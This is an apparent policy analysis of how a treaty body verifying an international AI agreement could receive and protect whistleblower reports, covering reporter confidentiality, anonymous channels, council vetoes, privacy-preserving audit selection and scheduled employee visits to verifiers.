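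The three-yearly review under Article 14 is meant to correct such weaknesses. NEIWA set up a working group in Rome in March 2023 to collect best practice on handling reports, so that authorities could learn from one another. The Belgian federal ombudsman and the Catalan anti-fraud office coordinated the resulting paper (NEIWA 2026). Under the draft agreement, the parties would also hold a review conference every three years. It would be a mistake to combine the two reviews, because the conference consists of governments, and one of them might want to rewrite a procedure that had just embarrassed it. The handlers should review their own procedures, probably every year, because AI changes a lot in three years.

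### A council that includes the accused

The draft agreement allows a closer test of how useful a sealed channel would be. Its Executive Council (at first only the United States and China) approves challenge inspections, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body. It makes all these decisions by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

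Suppose an engineer reports a prohibited training run that the American government is conducting at a military site, and the technical body has a secure channel, trained handlers and a protected archive. The first problem is that Article X of the draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so the American government would receive the report before anyone had checked it. Another paragraph of the same article allows the body to reveal a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary, but the draft has no rule on which paragraph prevails. The narrow European definition would help only here, because a channel that forwards everything to two governments can hardly count as confidential.

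The technical body might then decide to investigate, but the United States could veto that decision. An inspection would need American consent, and even if Washington eventually gave it, the accused state would have had extra time to hide the evidence. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call for an inspection, but as a member it learns of the request before that, when the discussion begins. The draft lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles only during those 24 hours.

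The accused state could also apply pressure more quietly. The Director-General serves a four-year term, and either government can refuse a second. Neither government can dismiss the Director-General on its own, because a recall also needs consensus. The Council's members pay the whole regular budget and decide how to divide it, and either can block its adoption.

A serious argument for this design is that Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on checking compliance through their own analysis, and unfiltered sharing lets each do that. If the United States blocked the inspection, China would still have the report and could direct its satellites at the site. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) own short account of the draft, compares the technical body's role as a neutral consolidator of information with that of the International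 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In practice, though, the draft relies on the rivalry between its two leading members to deter each from cheating.

That might work for detecting violations, but it is terrible for the engineer, because her report reaches both her own government and its main rival, and prosecutors could easily call that espionage. The arrangement would also fail if the two governments had a shared reason to ignore a violation. It looks better when the violator has no seat on the Council. If the French government were hiding a training run, it would have no vote on the inspection and no automatic right to read the report, so the technical body would be fairly independent of the accused without further safeguards.

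The web version distributes power quite differently.

| | Paper version (Scher and colleagues) | Web version (If Anyone Builds It) |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Consensus | Two-thirds |
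| Adopting the budget | The Council, by consensus | A conference of all parties, with one vote each |
| Who pays | Members of the Council | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |
| Raw information | All of it goes to the United States and China | Article X has no such clause |

In the web version, an inspection needs eight of the council's fifteen votes, so an accused state would have to persuade seven other members to withhold their support. In the paper version, its own refusal is enough. To block the appointment of a Director-General in the web version, it would need five allies. The web version is clearly safer for reporters but would be harder to agree on, because the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on inspections of their own military sites. In both versions, the United States or China would still sit on the council when accused.

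### Safeguards the treaty would need

Neither version of the draft has rules to keep an accused council member away from the office that receives reports, and the Directive and ISO 37002 do not cover this case. The safeguards that follow are therefore inferences from the weaknesses above, and nobody has tried them together.

A treaty article should establish the office and define its tasks, so that the Director-General cannot dissolve it. In both versions the Director-General can create and disband technical divisions, and could be pressured into disbanding the one that handles reports. The head of the office should serve a single long term, perhaps seven years, so that the head does not have to please a government to keep the job. All the parties could choose the head, and a panel of judges could decide on dismissal, only for stated misconduct.

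The office would cost little to run. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time posts. Covering both English and Mandarin takes 8.4 posts, or about ten after allowing for holidays and illness. Round-the-clock cover seems worth paying for because a reporter under surveillance may have only one chance to make contact. With a few technical experts, the office would be somewhat larger than the better-staffed European authorities but much smaller than a system of inspectors at every large data centre. All parties should fund it several years in advance, and the previous budget should continue if they fail to agree on a new one.

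Choosing handlers is harder. An American handler might pass a report about an American lab to the US government, and a Chinese handler might pass the same report to the Chinese government. Either government could threaten a handler's family, pension or passport. For reports from those two countries, the handlers should probably come from other states. They should also be permanent employees, since officials on loan from a government will want to return to their careers there. These rules would exclude many of the people who know most about AI, but the office could put technical questions to experts without showing them the report.

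A recusal rule could adapt the definition of impartiality that NEIWA received. Handlers would step aside if they were nationals of the accused state, had worked for its government or the lab, or had close relatives living there. But in a team of ten, colleagues who noticed that the Canadian had suddenly left a case would guess which country it concerned. A fixed rota that already took these ties into account would be safer, because nobody would have to withdraw. Governments should have no say over individual handlers. The draft gives the inspected state a right to approve the inspectors who enter its territory, and if that right extended to the people who read reports, an accused state could choose who read the reports against it.

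The most important safeguard is that council members should never see a raw report. The treaty would need an explicit exception to the clause on unfiltered sharing. The office would use the report as a lead and build its case from evidence it could safely show. The council would then receive a finding, for example that a building draws far more electricity than its declared use explains, supported by satellite images and chip records.

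Governments would object, with some reason, that they cannot approve an intrusive inspection based on a document they are not allowed to read, especially when a rival might have planted it. A small panel of judges from states outside the council could read the whole file and certify that the evidence is credible. Some reports will have no evidence that anyone else can find, and the office would have to hold those back or ask the reporter what risk she is willing to take. The panel would at least ensure that someone independent had considered them.

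The vote on inspections is where the powerful states will resist most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, has a better rule than either version of the draft. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the state that requested it nor the state under suspicion can vote. A council of two could not use that rule because nobody would be left to vote. If the United States and China insist on their veto, the other safeguards are still worth having, because refusing an inspection after an independent office had found good grounds for one would give the rival state strong reason for suspicion.

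Handlers will also need some protection. NEIWA notes in its submission that people who run internal channels can suffer retaliation for doing their work impartially, and a handler at the treaty body might face it from a whole government. IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information. Similar penalties would deter some handlers from yielding to pressure, but would not help one whose brother has just been fired at home as a form of pressure. That handler should be able to tell someone other than the Director-General, who may be pressured too. The treaty body could use ISO 37002 as written to set up a channel for reports about itself.

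## Confidentiality of the reporter's identity

A treaty body that follows the Directive would know who most of its reporters are, or could work it out, and would have to keep their identities confidential. The Directive calls this confidentiality an essential way to prevent retaliation (recital 82), since an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. Confidentiality matters even more to a lab employee who cannot rely on her own government for protection. The Directive's confidentiality rules would work for a treaty body, except the one that lets national investigators and courts obtain the reporter's name.

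### What Article 16 requires

Under Article 16(1) of the Directive, only the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports may learn the reporter's identity, unless she explicitly consents to wider disclosure. The rule also covers any other information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce her identity. A job title, a date, a favourite phrase or a document that only one department received can reveal who she is. A handler who deletes the name and circulates the rest of the report may therefore still break the rule.

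Article 16(2) allows disclosure of the reporter's identity without consent when EU or national law obliges the authority to disclose it in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. The obligation must be necessary and proportionate, so a prosecutor merely wanting to know the name is not enough. However, Article 3 leaves national rules on criminal procedure unchanged, so how easily a court can demand a name varies by country.

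The authority must tell the reporter before it discloses her identity and explain its reasons in writing, unless telling her would jeopardise the investigation or the proceedings (Article 16(3)). Article 23 requires states to penalise anyone who breaches the duty of confidentiality.

The case of Stanley Adams, a Maltese citizen who worked for the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, shows what can happen without such rules. Donnez (1980) described it to the European Parliament in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*. From March 1973 Adams gave the European Commission confidential documents about how Roche tied customers to its vitamins. Switzerland was outside the European Community, but the two had a trade agreement that declared the abuse of a dominant market position incompatible with its terms. The Commission investigated and fined Roche. Swiss police arrested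 Adams on 31 December 1974 and held him until March, and the courts gave him a suspended one-year sentence for economic espionage and betraying trade secrets. By Donnez's account, the Swiss courts treated his report to the Commission as an attack on national sovereignty.

Adams later sued the Commission, and in 1985 the Court of Justice ordered it to pay half of his losses. Commission officials had given Roche's subsidiaries copies of the leaked papers, which Roche used to identify him as the source. The officials also failed to warn Adams when they learned that Roche was considering a criminal complaint. The Court held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had returned to Switzerland. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012), a study of the case, calls the decision flawed.

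Article 16 addresses both of the Commission's mistakes. The copies were information from which Roche could deduce the source, and a warning might have kept Adams out of Switzerland. A treaty body could adopt these parts of the article in its own rules, but it could not have stopped the arrest. The trade agreement that Switzerland had signed did not stop it either.

### The rest of the file

Article 16(4) of the Directive also forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets in a report beyond what proper follow-up requires. A treaty body for AI would need a stricter rule, because a report about a prohibited training method could describe the method well enough for a reader to copy it. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans the sharing of prohibited research, but would also send every report to the American and Chinese governments. Handlers should ask reporters for proof that a lab used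 the method and discourage them from sending instructions for it.

Article 17 applies EU data protection law to reports and bars authorities from collecting personal data that are clearly irrelevant. Data protection law gives people the right to ask what an organisation holds about them and where it came from, which an accused manager could use to find the source. Under Recitals 84 and 85, states should therefore restrict this right where necessary to prevent attempts to identify the reporter. A treaty body outside the European Union would write its own data rules and should include the same restriction.

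Article 18 requires the authority to keep a record of every report, but only for as long as is necessary and proportionate. If a reporter phones on a recorded line, the authority may, with her consent, keep the recording or a full transcript. If the line is unrecorded, it may write minutes of the call. The authority must give her the chance to check and correct the transcript or minutes and sign them to show she agrees.

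Recordings and signed minutes are good evidence in court, but a voice or signature can identify the reporter if a foreign intelligence service breaks into the archive. A treaty body should keep unsigned minutes, destroy recordings, and store names on a separate system from the reports. It should not delete the names too soon, because a reporter may need to prove years later that she made the report.

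Under Article 22, the people and companies accused in a report also keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and authorities must protect their identity while the investigation lasts. A treaty body can hide a lab's name only until inspectors arrive. It can and should hide the names of individual managers for much longer, because the draft treaty requires states to penalise people who carry out restricted research, and a government that ordered the research might want to blame a subordinate.

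Article 22 also gives the accused the right to see their file, which may contain the report. This right can conflict with the reporter's confidentiality, and the Directive addresses the conflict through the exception in Article 16(2).

### Whether a court should be able to obtain the name

The override makes sense in a national system. Suppose a bank clerk reports a colleague for taking bribes, and prosecutors charge him mainly on her word. He may know that she owes him money or wants his job, but he cannot point this out without knowing who accused him. If the court kept her name from him, it could send an innocent man to prison.

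There is a good argument that a treaty body should drop the override and never reveal a reporter's name without her consent. The override exists mainly to protect an accused person's defence, but a treaty body puts nobody on trial. Its findings are about states and can rest on what its inspectors see rather than on what the reporter wrote, so no defendant would need to know her name.

The override is mainly meant to safeguard the defence. Recital 82 says that disclosure should be possible "in particular" for that purpose, which leaves room for other uses, such as police questioning the reporter as a witness. This wider reach is a further reason to drop the override. In a treaty, the phrase "investigations by national authorities" could include an espionage inquiry into the reporter. If the trade agreement had contained such a clause, the Swiss police could have asked the Commission to name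 its source.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body does not punish individuals. After finding a violation, its Executive Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states take protective action. But a report could still lead to a trial at home, because states must penalise the researchers involved. The argument for keeping the reporter's identity secret therefore holds only if the treaty body gives national prosecutors its inspectors' evidence and withholds the report. If a prosecutor used the report itself as evidence, the defendant would have a fair claim to know who wrote it.

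The premise that findings can rest on inspection evidence is strongest for physical violations. If inspectors count 5,000 undeclared chips in a hall, the finding doesn't depend on who told them to look, and the state can dispute the count. The case against Roche similarly rested on the company's contracts with its customers, which Roche could contest without questioning Adams. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's finding on one vitamin, B3.

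The premise is weaker for research. A few people developing a new training method on ordinary computers leave little for inspectors to find, and an unconfirmed report may be the only evidence. The treaty body could still use the report to decide whom to interview or which chip records to check, or ask the reporter to let it use more of what she knows. If nothing confirms the report, the body should make no finding against the state. Some real violations would then go unpunished, which is a serious drawback. The override would probably not lead to many of them being punished, though, because few people would report a government that could later obtain their name.

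An accused state will also demand to know the source, and may say that a rival invented the story. The state could better clear itself by opening the site. The panel of judges that reviews the file before an inspection could also question the reporter on the state's behalf. Governments already accept this kind of secrecy from one another. When intelligence agencies share information, the recipient commonly needs the originating agency's permission to pass it on, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty body might borrow such practices. Requiring a lab employee's explicit consent before disclosing her identity would give her similar control.

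The demand for the reporter's name will be hardest to resist when inspectors find nothing, because the treaty body will have used up an inspection and embarrassed a government. It should still keep the name secret, since finding nothing does not prove that the reporter lied. A narrow exception for deliberate lies would be defensible if the treaty body's own judges decided when it applied.

Even if the treaty body's own rules contained no override, a national court could still seize its servers or order its staff to testify. The treaty would have to give the body legal immunity, much as the 1946 convention on privileges and immunities makes the United Nations' archives inviolable. The immunity would not cover reports that reach the body through a national authority. The draft requires each party to set up domestic channels that connect with the technical body's system, and a court in the home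 state could order the domestic office to open its files. The treaty body should accept reports from these offices but never send a name back to them.

### The rule in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes an exception to confidentiality, but its wording is vaguer. The technical body and the parties may disclose a reporter's identity "only when strictly necessary and with protective measures in place". The draft does not specify what the disclosure must be necessary for or who decides. It does not require anyone to warn the reporter, and it does not mention information from which others could deduce her identity. The web version, *Article X*, uses the same wording.

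An older treaty, Convention No. 81 on labour inspection, has a stricter rule. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted it in 1947, and the text is in the annex to the ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022). Inspectors must treat the source of any complaint as "absolutely confidential" and must not hint to the employer that a complaint led to their visit, though national law may make exceptions to both duties.

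| | Article 16 of the Directive | ILO Convention No. 81 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | The reporter's name and anything that points to it | The source of a complaint, and the fact that it prompted a visit | The identity of reporters, their families and close associates |
| Exceptions | Consent, or a legal duty in an investigation or court case | Whatever national law allows | Strict necessity |
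| Warning to the reporter | Required, unless it would harm the case | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consequence of a leak | Penalties under national law | None set for this duty | A violation of the treaty |

The draft is stronger than the Directive on leaks. A state that passed a reporter's name to her lab would be breaking the treaty, just as it would by hiding a data centre, and could face the same measures. But measures such as giving up AI hardware only make sense against states, so the technical body would need penalties like the IAEA's for any of its own staff who sold a name. It could also be hard to prove who leaked a name, because the technical body, Washington and Beijing would all hold the same report and each could blame the others.

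The best rule for a treaty would combine parts of all three texts. It would replace the "strictly necessary" test with explicit consent, keep both identifying details and the existence of a report secret, and still treat a leak by a state as a violation. The treaty body should also warn the reporter as soon as it suspects that someone has identified her, whether or not it caused the leak.

### A report that six people could have written

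Suppose a lab hides a prohibited training run. For 40 hours one weekend, it switches off the meter that sends data about its chips to the treaty body. Six engineers know about it, and one of them reports it and gives the dates.

Article 16(1) covers the reporter's name, but it must also cover the dates and the detail about the meter, because anyone at the lab who read them could narrow the source down to six engineers. In effect the whole report identifies her, so none of it may go beyond the authorised staff without her consent. A one-in-six chance would not convince a court that she made the report, but an employer could move all six engineers off the project, and a government could search all six phones, harming five people who had not made the report.

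The handler should therefore first ask the engineer who else knows, since the engineer can answer this better than anyone in the treaty body. The next step is to look for the same fact in sources that more people can see. The electricity supplier may have recorded the lab's consumption that weekend, and satellite images may show the cooling system running hard. The treaty body's own data should contain a 40-hour gap. If its monitoring staff would have noticed the gap even without the report, the treaty body can ask the lab to explain it, as it would ask any other lab.

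The explanation must be true. If a treaty body invented a satellite image to protect a reporter and anyone found out, it would lose its credibility and be of no use to the next reporter.

Inspectors can also reveal the engineer's identity. If they go straight to the meter and ask about that weekend, the lab will know what the report said. They should request records for the whole quarter and visit several halls, even though this takes longer and gives the lab more time to hide evidence.

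If no evidence exists beyond the reporter's account, the treaty body needs her explicit consent to proceed, and she cannot give meaningful consent unless the handler has told her which details the lab would see. She may prefer to wait until she has changed jobs or left the country. Leaving this decision to her will sometimes delay an inspection, but it is justified because she could go to prison.

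### When an inspection gives the reporter away

Richter and Kusner (July 2026) argue in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that a confidential channel is not enough, because the lab sees the inspectors arrive even if nobody leaks anything. If only a few employees knew about a problem, an audit soon afterwards can show who probably reported it. The paper looks for ways to choose audits that let each reporter plausibly deny having reported.

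In their model, an auditor oversees a fixed number of targets, which may be whole companies or single teams, over a fixed number of rounds. In each round the auditor receives new reports in secret and audits one target, and everybody can see which one. The adversary is the audited organisation, which knows how the auditor chooses targets and, in the worst case, knows about every report except one. It tries to tell whether the engineer filed that report or kept quiet.

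An auditor who always goes to the most-reported lab gives the reporter away almost completely. With 50 labs and no other reports, her lab is certain to be audited if she reports, but has only a 2% chance if she doesn't, because the auditor then picks at random. If the lab had thought there was a 50% chance that she had reported, it would be 98% sure once the auditor arrived.

Richter and Kusner want the auditor to add enough randomness that the probability of any pattern of audits differs between the two worlds by at most a chosen number, δ (delta). This is a form of differential privacy, a standard way of limiting what published results reveal about one person's data. They prove that seeing the audits can then improve the lab's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. With δ at 0.10, a lab that would be right 50% of the time without the audits would be right at most 55% of the time with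 them. The guarantee covers each report separately, so if the same engineer filed five, the limit would rise to 75%.

Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to the count of reports about each target, auditing the target with the highest noisy count, and then restarting that target's count. The noise hides small differences between counts but not large ones. In their simulations, this method performed nearly as well as an auditor who ignored privacy. The more obvious method, ignoring the reports some of the time and picking a target at random, performs badly. With 50 targets and δ at 0.10, the auditor would have to choose at random about 90% of the time and would miss the most-reported target in at least 88% of rounds.

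Those simulations don't fit a treaty body well. One of them had 50 targets and 1,000 rounds, and the most-reported target received an average of one report per round. With δ at 0.10, the noise in a count after 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about ten reports. A treaty body might receive one serious report about a secret site in several years, which would be too little to distinguish from that noise.

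This problem follows from the guarantee itself, so better mathematics would not remove it. The lab learns little from the audits only because one report has little effect on them. With δ at 0.10, a single report can raise the chance that inspectors ever visit the site by at most ten percentage points, whatever method the auditor uses. A treaty body that accepted that limit would ignore most of the reports it exists to receive. The method may still be useful for declared data centres, where many minor reports could build up over time. Even there, it counts reports without weighing their quality, which would help a rival that sent false ones.

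Richter and Kusner also assume an auditor who keeps the reports secret, which the draft treaty's technical body could not do. They acknowledge that their guarantee gives no protection when an audit is too narrow or the organisation has other clues.

A treaty body could still use a weaker version of the idea by carrying out some inspections that no report prompted. ILO Convention No. 81 relies on this. Labour inspectors also make visits without any complaint, so an employer cannot tell why an inspector has come. The employer would know more about the reason for a challenge inspection, because the draft requires credible information about dangerous activity before one can take place.

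Suppose that a country has 100 declared data centres and the treaty body inspects 20 of them a year, five because of reports and 15 chosen at random from the rest. Three quarters of the inspected labs would have had no reporter. If a lab thought there was a 50% chance that its engineer had reported it, an inspection would raise that to about 86%. This is well above the 55% under the strict guarantee, but if every inspection followed a report, the lab would be certain. Inspectors would still act on all five reports.

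Random inspections give less cover to someone who reports an undeclared site, because nobody inspects warehouses at random. The treaty could extend random inspections to every building with enough electrical power for thousands of chips, though governments would probably resist that. These reporters would have to rely more on the accused government not knowing what other evidence exists. The adversary in the model knows about every other report, but a real government cannot be sure what a rival's satellites have photographed or whether a supplier has talked. If the treaty body can find evidence of that kind before it sends inspectors, there is a believable explanation for the inspection other than the reporter. But finding that evidence could take longer than a prohibited training run, which may finish in under two weeks.

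## Anonymous reports and safe ways to make contact

Confidentiality rules protect reporters who give the treaty body their names, but some will not want to. If an engineer reports an undeclared hall of chips, her report is confidential when she tells a handler who she is and he keeps that to himself, and anonymous when she posts a letter without a name or return address. If her report is anonymous, a court that seized the file would not find her name in it. An unsigned letter may still contain details that point to her, and the handler should then guard it as carefully as if she had signed it.

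An employee whose government watches her may have no safe way to send a report. For her, the means of contact may matter more than any rule about whether reports must be signed.

### What European law leaves to each country

Article 6(2) of the Directive lets each member state decide whether employers and competent authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports, except where another EU law already requires it. An authority in one country may therefore have to investigate an anonymous report that an authority in another country could ignore.

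Under Article 6(3), people who report anonymously but are later identified and suffer retaliation have the same protection as people who gave their names, provided they meet the usual conditions. The rule has no exception for states whose authorities refuse anonymous reports.

The European Commission reviewed the national laws and found that only about half deal with anonymous reports. Most of those require competent authorities, or everyone who runs a reporting channel, to accept and follow up on such reports. A few allow exceptions, for example from the duties to acknowledge a report and give feedback, and one state has a completely different procedure for anonymous reports.

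In April 2026 NEIWA described national practice on anonymous reports as "ranging from total prohibition to full acceptance". It asked the Commission to require all EU countries to accept them, because anonymity can help people come forward when the risks are high. The EU has not decided whether to do this. The Commission was still evaluating the Directive on 27 November 2026, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije) about a meeting of national experts that day.

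National authorities disagree about how to handle anonymous reports. The European Commission insists that if a state requires anonymous reports to be accepted, they must get the same follow-up as other reports, and the people who make them must have the same procedural rights. One remark in the NEIWA submission is that authorities would need a special system to do this, so governments may prefer not to require acceptance at all. This objection is weaker for a treaty body, which would need one system for all its members instead of dozens for separate authorities.

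### Thirty whistleblowers, four of them anonymous

There is little evidence on how many people would use an anonymous channel. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic articles. They recorded 58 items of information per case, including the whistleblower's motives and whom they told first and last. Where the sources did not settle a point, the paper gives a range.

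Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and all four obtained it at first. Reporters at the *New York Times* kept Thomas Tamm's name secret, and the source of the Panama Papers concealed their own identity. Chelsea Manning leaked anonymously to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner to *The Intercept*. Manning and Winner later lost their anonymity and went to prison.

The true share is probably higher than 13%, because, as Beri and Baker point out, a list of famous whistleblowers will tend to leave out anonymous ones. Their sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. Even a random sample of 30 with four anonymous cases would be compatible with a true share from about 4% to 31%.

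Beri and Baker think that stress also kept the number down, since people in distress may not plan carefully. They mention other reasons for giving a name, such as wanting to clear it after taking part in the wrongdoing, or believing that publicity makes retaliation easier to notice and so less likely. More than four people wanted safety. Eight whistleblowers sought protection or anonymity at some point, and between 57% and 67% of the sample suffered retaliation.

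Two other details in the study may matter more to a treaty body than the 13%. All four anonymous sources went to journalists or WikiLeaks, so the study cannot show how well anonymous reports to a public authority work. Half of the 30 first told someone inside their organisation, although at least 83% eventually went outside. An engineer who has already complained to her manager will be the first suspect when inspectors arrive, even if her report to them was anonymous. An anonymous channel therefore protects people best if they know about it before they complain to anyone.

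Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. The lawyer would know the reporter's name but not share it with the office. Using a lawyer would suit an employee whose company is deceiving the government. It would be less suitable if the government is the violator, because a local lawyer depends on the government for a licence to practise and may also be under surveillance.

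### Whether a treaty body should accept unsigned reports

A treaty body would need the same rule on anonymity for reporters in every country. It could reject anonymous reports, accept only anonymous reports, or let reporters choose whether to give their names.

Governments might well prefer a ban on anonymous reports. A handler can check that a named person works at the lab and judge how reliable she seems. A state that expects a rival to invent accusations will also want to be able to penalise whoever makes them.

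But a ban on anonymous reports would exclude the employees with the most to fear, often for no good reason. If a letter gives the address of a hall with 3,000 undeclared chips, the treaty body can check satellite images of the building without knowing who wrote the letter. A ban also would not stop a determined rival, whose intelligence service could recruit an employee willing to sign.

Compulsory anonymity would have one great advantage, since the treaty body could not leak names it did not have. This would be especially useful under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sends everything the technical body receives to the American and Chinese governments. But the body could not warn a reporter in danger. The European Commission knew who Stanley Adams was, so it could have told him that Roche was considering a criminal complaint. The treaty body also could not confirm to a court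 or a foreign immigration office that someone was its source, and it might mistake five letters from one person for letters from five witnesses.

The best rule is to let reporters choose whether to give their names, and to let those who begin anonymously give them later. The treaty body could write this into its own procedures without any change in national law. It would then have to manage three problems that come with anonymous reports.

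The most obvious drawback of anonymous reports is that handlers cannot check who the reporter is, so they have less reason to believe the report. To illustrate how much this might matter with invented numbers, suppose one in ten signed reports of a hidden site is true, but only one in 50 unsigned ones, and that a check of satellite images flags 80% of real sites and wrongly flags 5% of other sites. If the check flags the site, the signed report has a 64% chance of being true and the unsigned one 25%. If a second, independent check of the same quality, perhaps of electricity records, also flagged the site, the unsigned report's chance would rise to 84%. The treaty body can therefore make up for a missing name with more checks if the violation leaves traces, but an unsigned report of a violation that leaves none is worth much less.

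A good reporting form would also help. The NEIWA submission includes a request for guidance on what a report should contain. A treaty body's form could ask where the chips are, how many racks the reporter saw, when she saw them and how she knows what they are for. An insider can answer these questions more easily than a forger, who has to guess. The answers can also identify the insider, so the form should warn her and let her leave questions blank.

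Anonymity may also bring more false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false reports regularly led to punishment, companies would have less reason to obey the law because they would expect to suffer either way. The same would be true of states under a treaty. The American securities regulator received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say that its team of 30 to 50 is far too small. On those figures, each member would have 500 to 830 tips a year to read. A treaty body would receive fewer reports, unless a rival state flooded it with false ones.

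The third drawback is that the handler may be unable to contact the reporter. A handler who receives an unsigned letter cannot ask what the writer meant by "the new building". An online platform with an anonymous inbox, like the one the EU's AI Office runs, solves part of this problem, because the reporter can log in again with a code and read the handler's questions. But this works only if she returns to the site, and each visit is another chance for someone to notice.

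The code could also help a reporter who is dismissed. Under Article 21 of the Directive, a court presumes that a dismissal was retaliation only if the employee first shows that she made a report. This may be hard to prove if she reported anonymously, but the treaty body could use the code to confirm that the report was hers. Memorising the code would be safer than keeping it on her phone, where police could find it and use it to link her to the report.

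### Writing, calling and meeting

Article 12(2) of the Directive requires external channels to accept reports both in writing and orally. Reporters must be able to speak by telephone or another voice messaging system and, if they ask, to meet staff in person within a reasonable time. But Article 9(2) lets employers offer written reporting, oral reporting or both.

Some authorities find the duty to hold meetings a burden. According to one remark to NEIWA, authorities cannot filter requests because they must meet anyone who asks without knowing what the meeting is about, and they should decide whether a meeting is worthwhile. According to another, a web platform should be compulsory because nothing else guarantees protection. In Europe both proposals are sensible, since most reporters can safely use a website and the authorities have few staff.

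A treaty body has nearly the reverse priorities. Baker and colleagues considered how an employee could reach a foreign recipient if her own state wanted to stop her. They expect such a state to block or alter messages as well as punish the senders, and they found the standard tools inadequate. TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, a VPN routes traffic through another server, and Tor passes it through several relays so that no single one knows both ends. All three protect a message in transit, but not from a state that is watching the employee's room or laptop.

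| Means of contact | What a watchful home state could learn | Whether the treaty body knows who is reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | The text, from a tampered computer or a camera | Only if she tells it |
| Letter | The text, if the state opens the post | Only if she tells it |
| Telephone | Her number, her voice and what she said | Only if she tells it, though staff hear her voice |
| Meeting that she requests | That she asked for it and went | Usually |
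| Regular visits by many employees | That she went, like all her colleagues | It knows who came |

A meeting is therefore the most promising of the means in Article 12(2), but under the Directive the reporter has to request it by one of the unsafe routes. Even if her request arrives safely, anyone who sees her walk into the building can guess why, because only people with something to report ask for such meetings.

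The treaty body should still have a website and a telephone line. Baker and colleagues accept that Tor and similar tools may be enough for people nobody watches closely. Those people probably include the electrician who wired the hall and the engineer who sold networking equipment for it, especially if they live in another country.

### Visits for everyone

Baker and colleagues propose an agreement under which employees would not have to ask for a meeting. It would require a state to send relevant employees at regular intervals to a building that the verifier has physically secured, perhaps a small office near the lab. Because all of these employees would go, a visit would not mark anyone as a source. All visits would also last equally long, because if most employees left after half an hour and one stayed for two hours, the lab would know whom to question.

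The lab might try to keep some employees away or send actors in their place. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, ask visitors questions that someone in their job should be able to answer, and check that the number of staff is normal for such a project. Each actor would also be another person who could report the deception.

Inside the building, the verifier could ask the employee whether the lab's declarations match what she knows. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this without revealing the lab's secrets. The lab puts the declarations on a computer, and the employee reads the parts about her own work while one person from the lab and one from the verifier supervise without seeing the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, a short code calculated from the files, which shows that they are the same ones the lab declared elsewhere. An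 engineer who has never suspected a violation might find that the lab has declared 500 chips for a project on which she used 2,000.

The lab and the verifier would agree in advance what the verifier's staff may ask and what employees may disclose. Employees could tell the lab if the staff pressed them for trade secrets. These safeguards matter to governments because an office where engineers talk privately to foreign officials would otherwise be a good place to recruit spies.

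Baker and colleagues describe these measures as protecting anonymity. In the sense used here, the visits are confidential rather than anonymous, because the staff know whom they are talking to. A treaty body could get closer to anonymity by having every visitor put an identical sealed envelope in a box, most of them empty. With half-hour visits, one room can receive 16 people in an eight-hour day, so if staff opened the box once every five-day week, a note could have come from any of 80 people. Replies could appear under code words on a screen that every visitor reads, so the writer could answer a question at her next visit without speaking.

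Scheduled visits are slow, however. If each employee goes once every three months, someone who learns of a violation will wait 45 days on average, but a prohibited training run can finish in less than two weeks. If six people know and their visits fall at random, the first will go after about 13 days on average, but that person may not be willing to talk. Visits would therefore reveal a finished run more often than they would stop one in progress. Learning of a finished run is still useful, because the lab would have to keep the resulting model hidden for years.

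### Who would have to come

The scheme would need few resources at the scale of a single AI project. The longest contributor list that Baker and colleagues counted, for Gemini, has only 1,254 names. Developers also mark some people as core contributors: 712 for Gemini, 222 for Llama 3 and 85 for GPT-4. The companies define "contributor" and "core contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centres.

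If all 1,254 Gemini contributors visited a treaty body for half an hour every three months, the visits would take 2,508 hours a year. A room used eight hours a day, 250 days a year, provides 2,000 hours, so the body would need about one and a quarter rooms. On the same schedule, the 85 core contributors to GPT-4 would need one room for about a month each year.

Suppliers would be much harder to cover. Baker and colleagues estimate that the chip manufacturer TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000 employees. The same timetable would take 200,000 hours a year at each company, enough to fill 100 rooms. They suggest inviting mainly the most relevant employees, and accept that this would miss some people who have relevant information.

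A treaty body could also invite randomly chosen employees to meetings. If it invited 2,000 of TSMC's 100,000 employees every three months, two rooms would be enough for the meetings. If 200 employees knew about a secret chip order, there would be a 98% chance of inviting at least one of them in a given quarter. If only ten knew, the chance would be 18%. Random invitations would therefore work well against violations that require many people, but poorly against carefully hidden ones.

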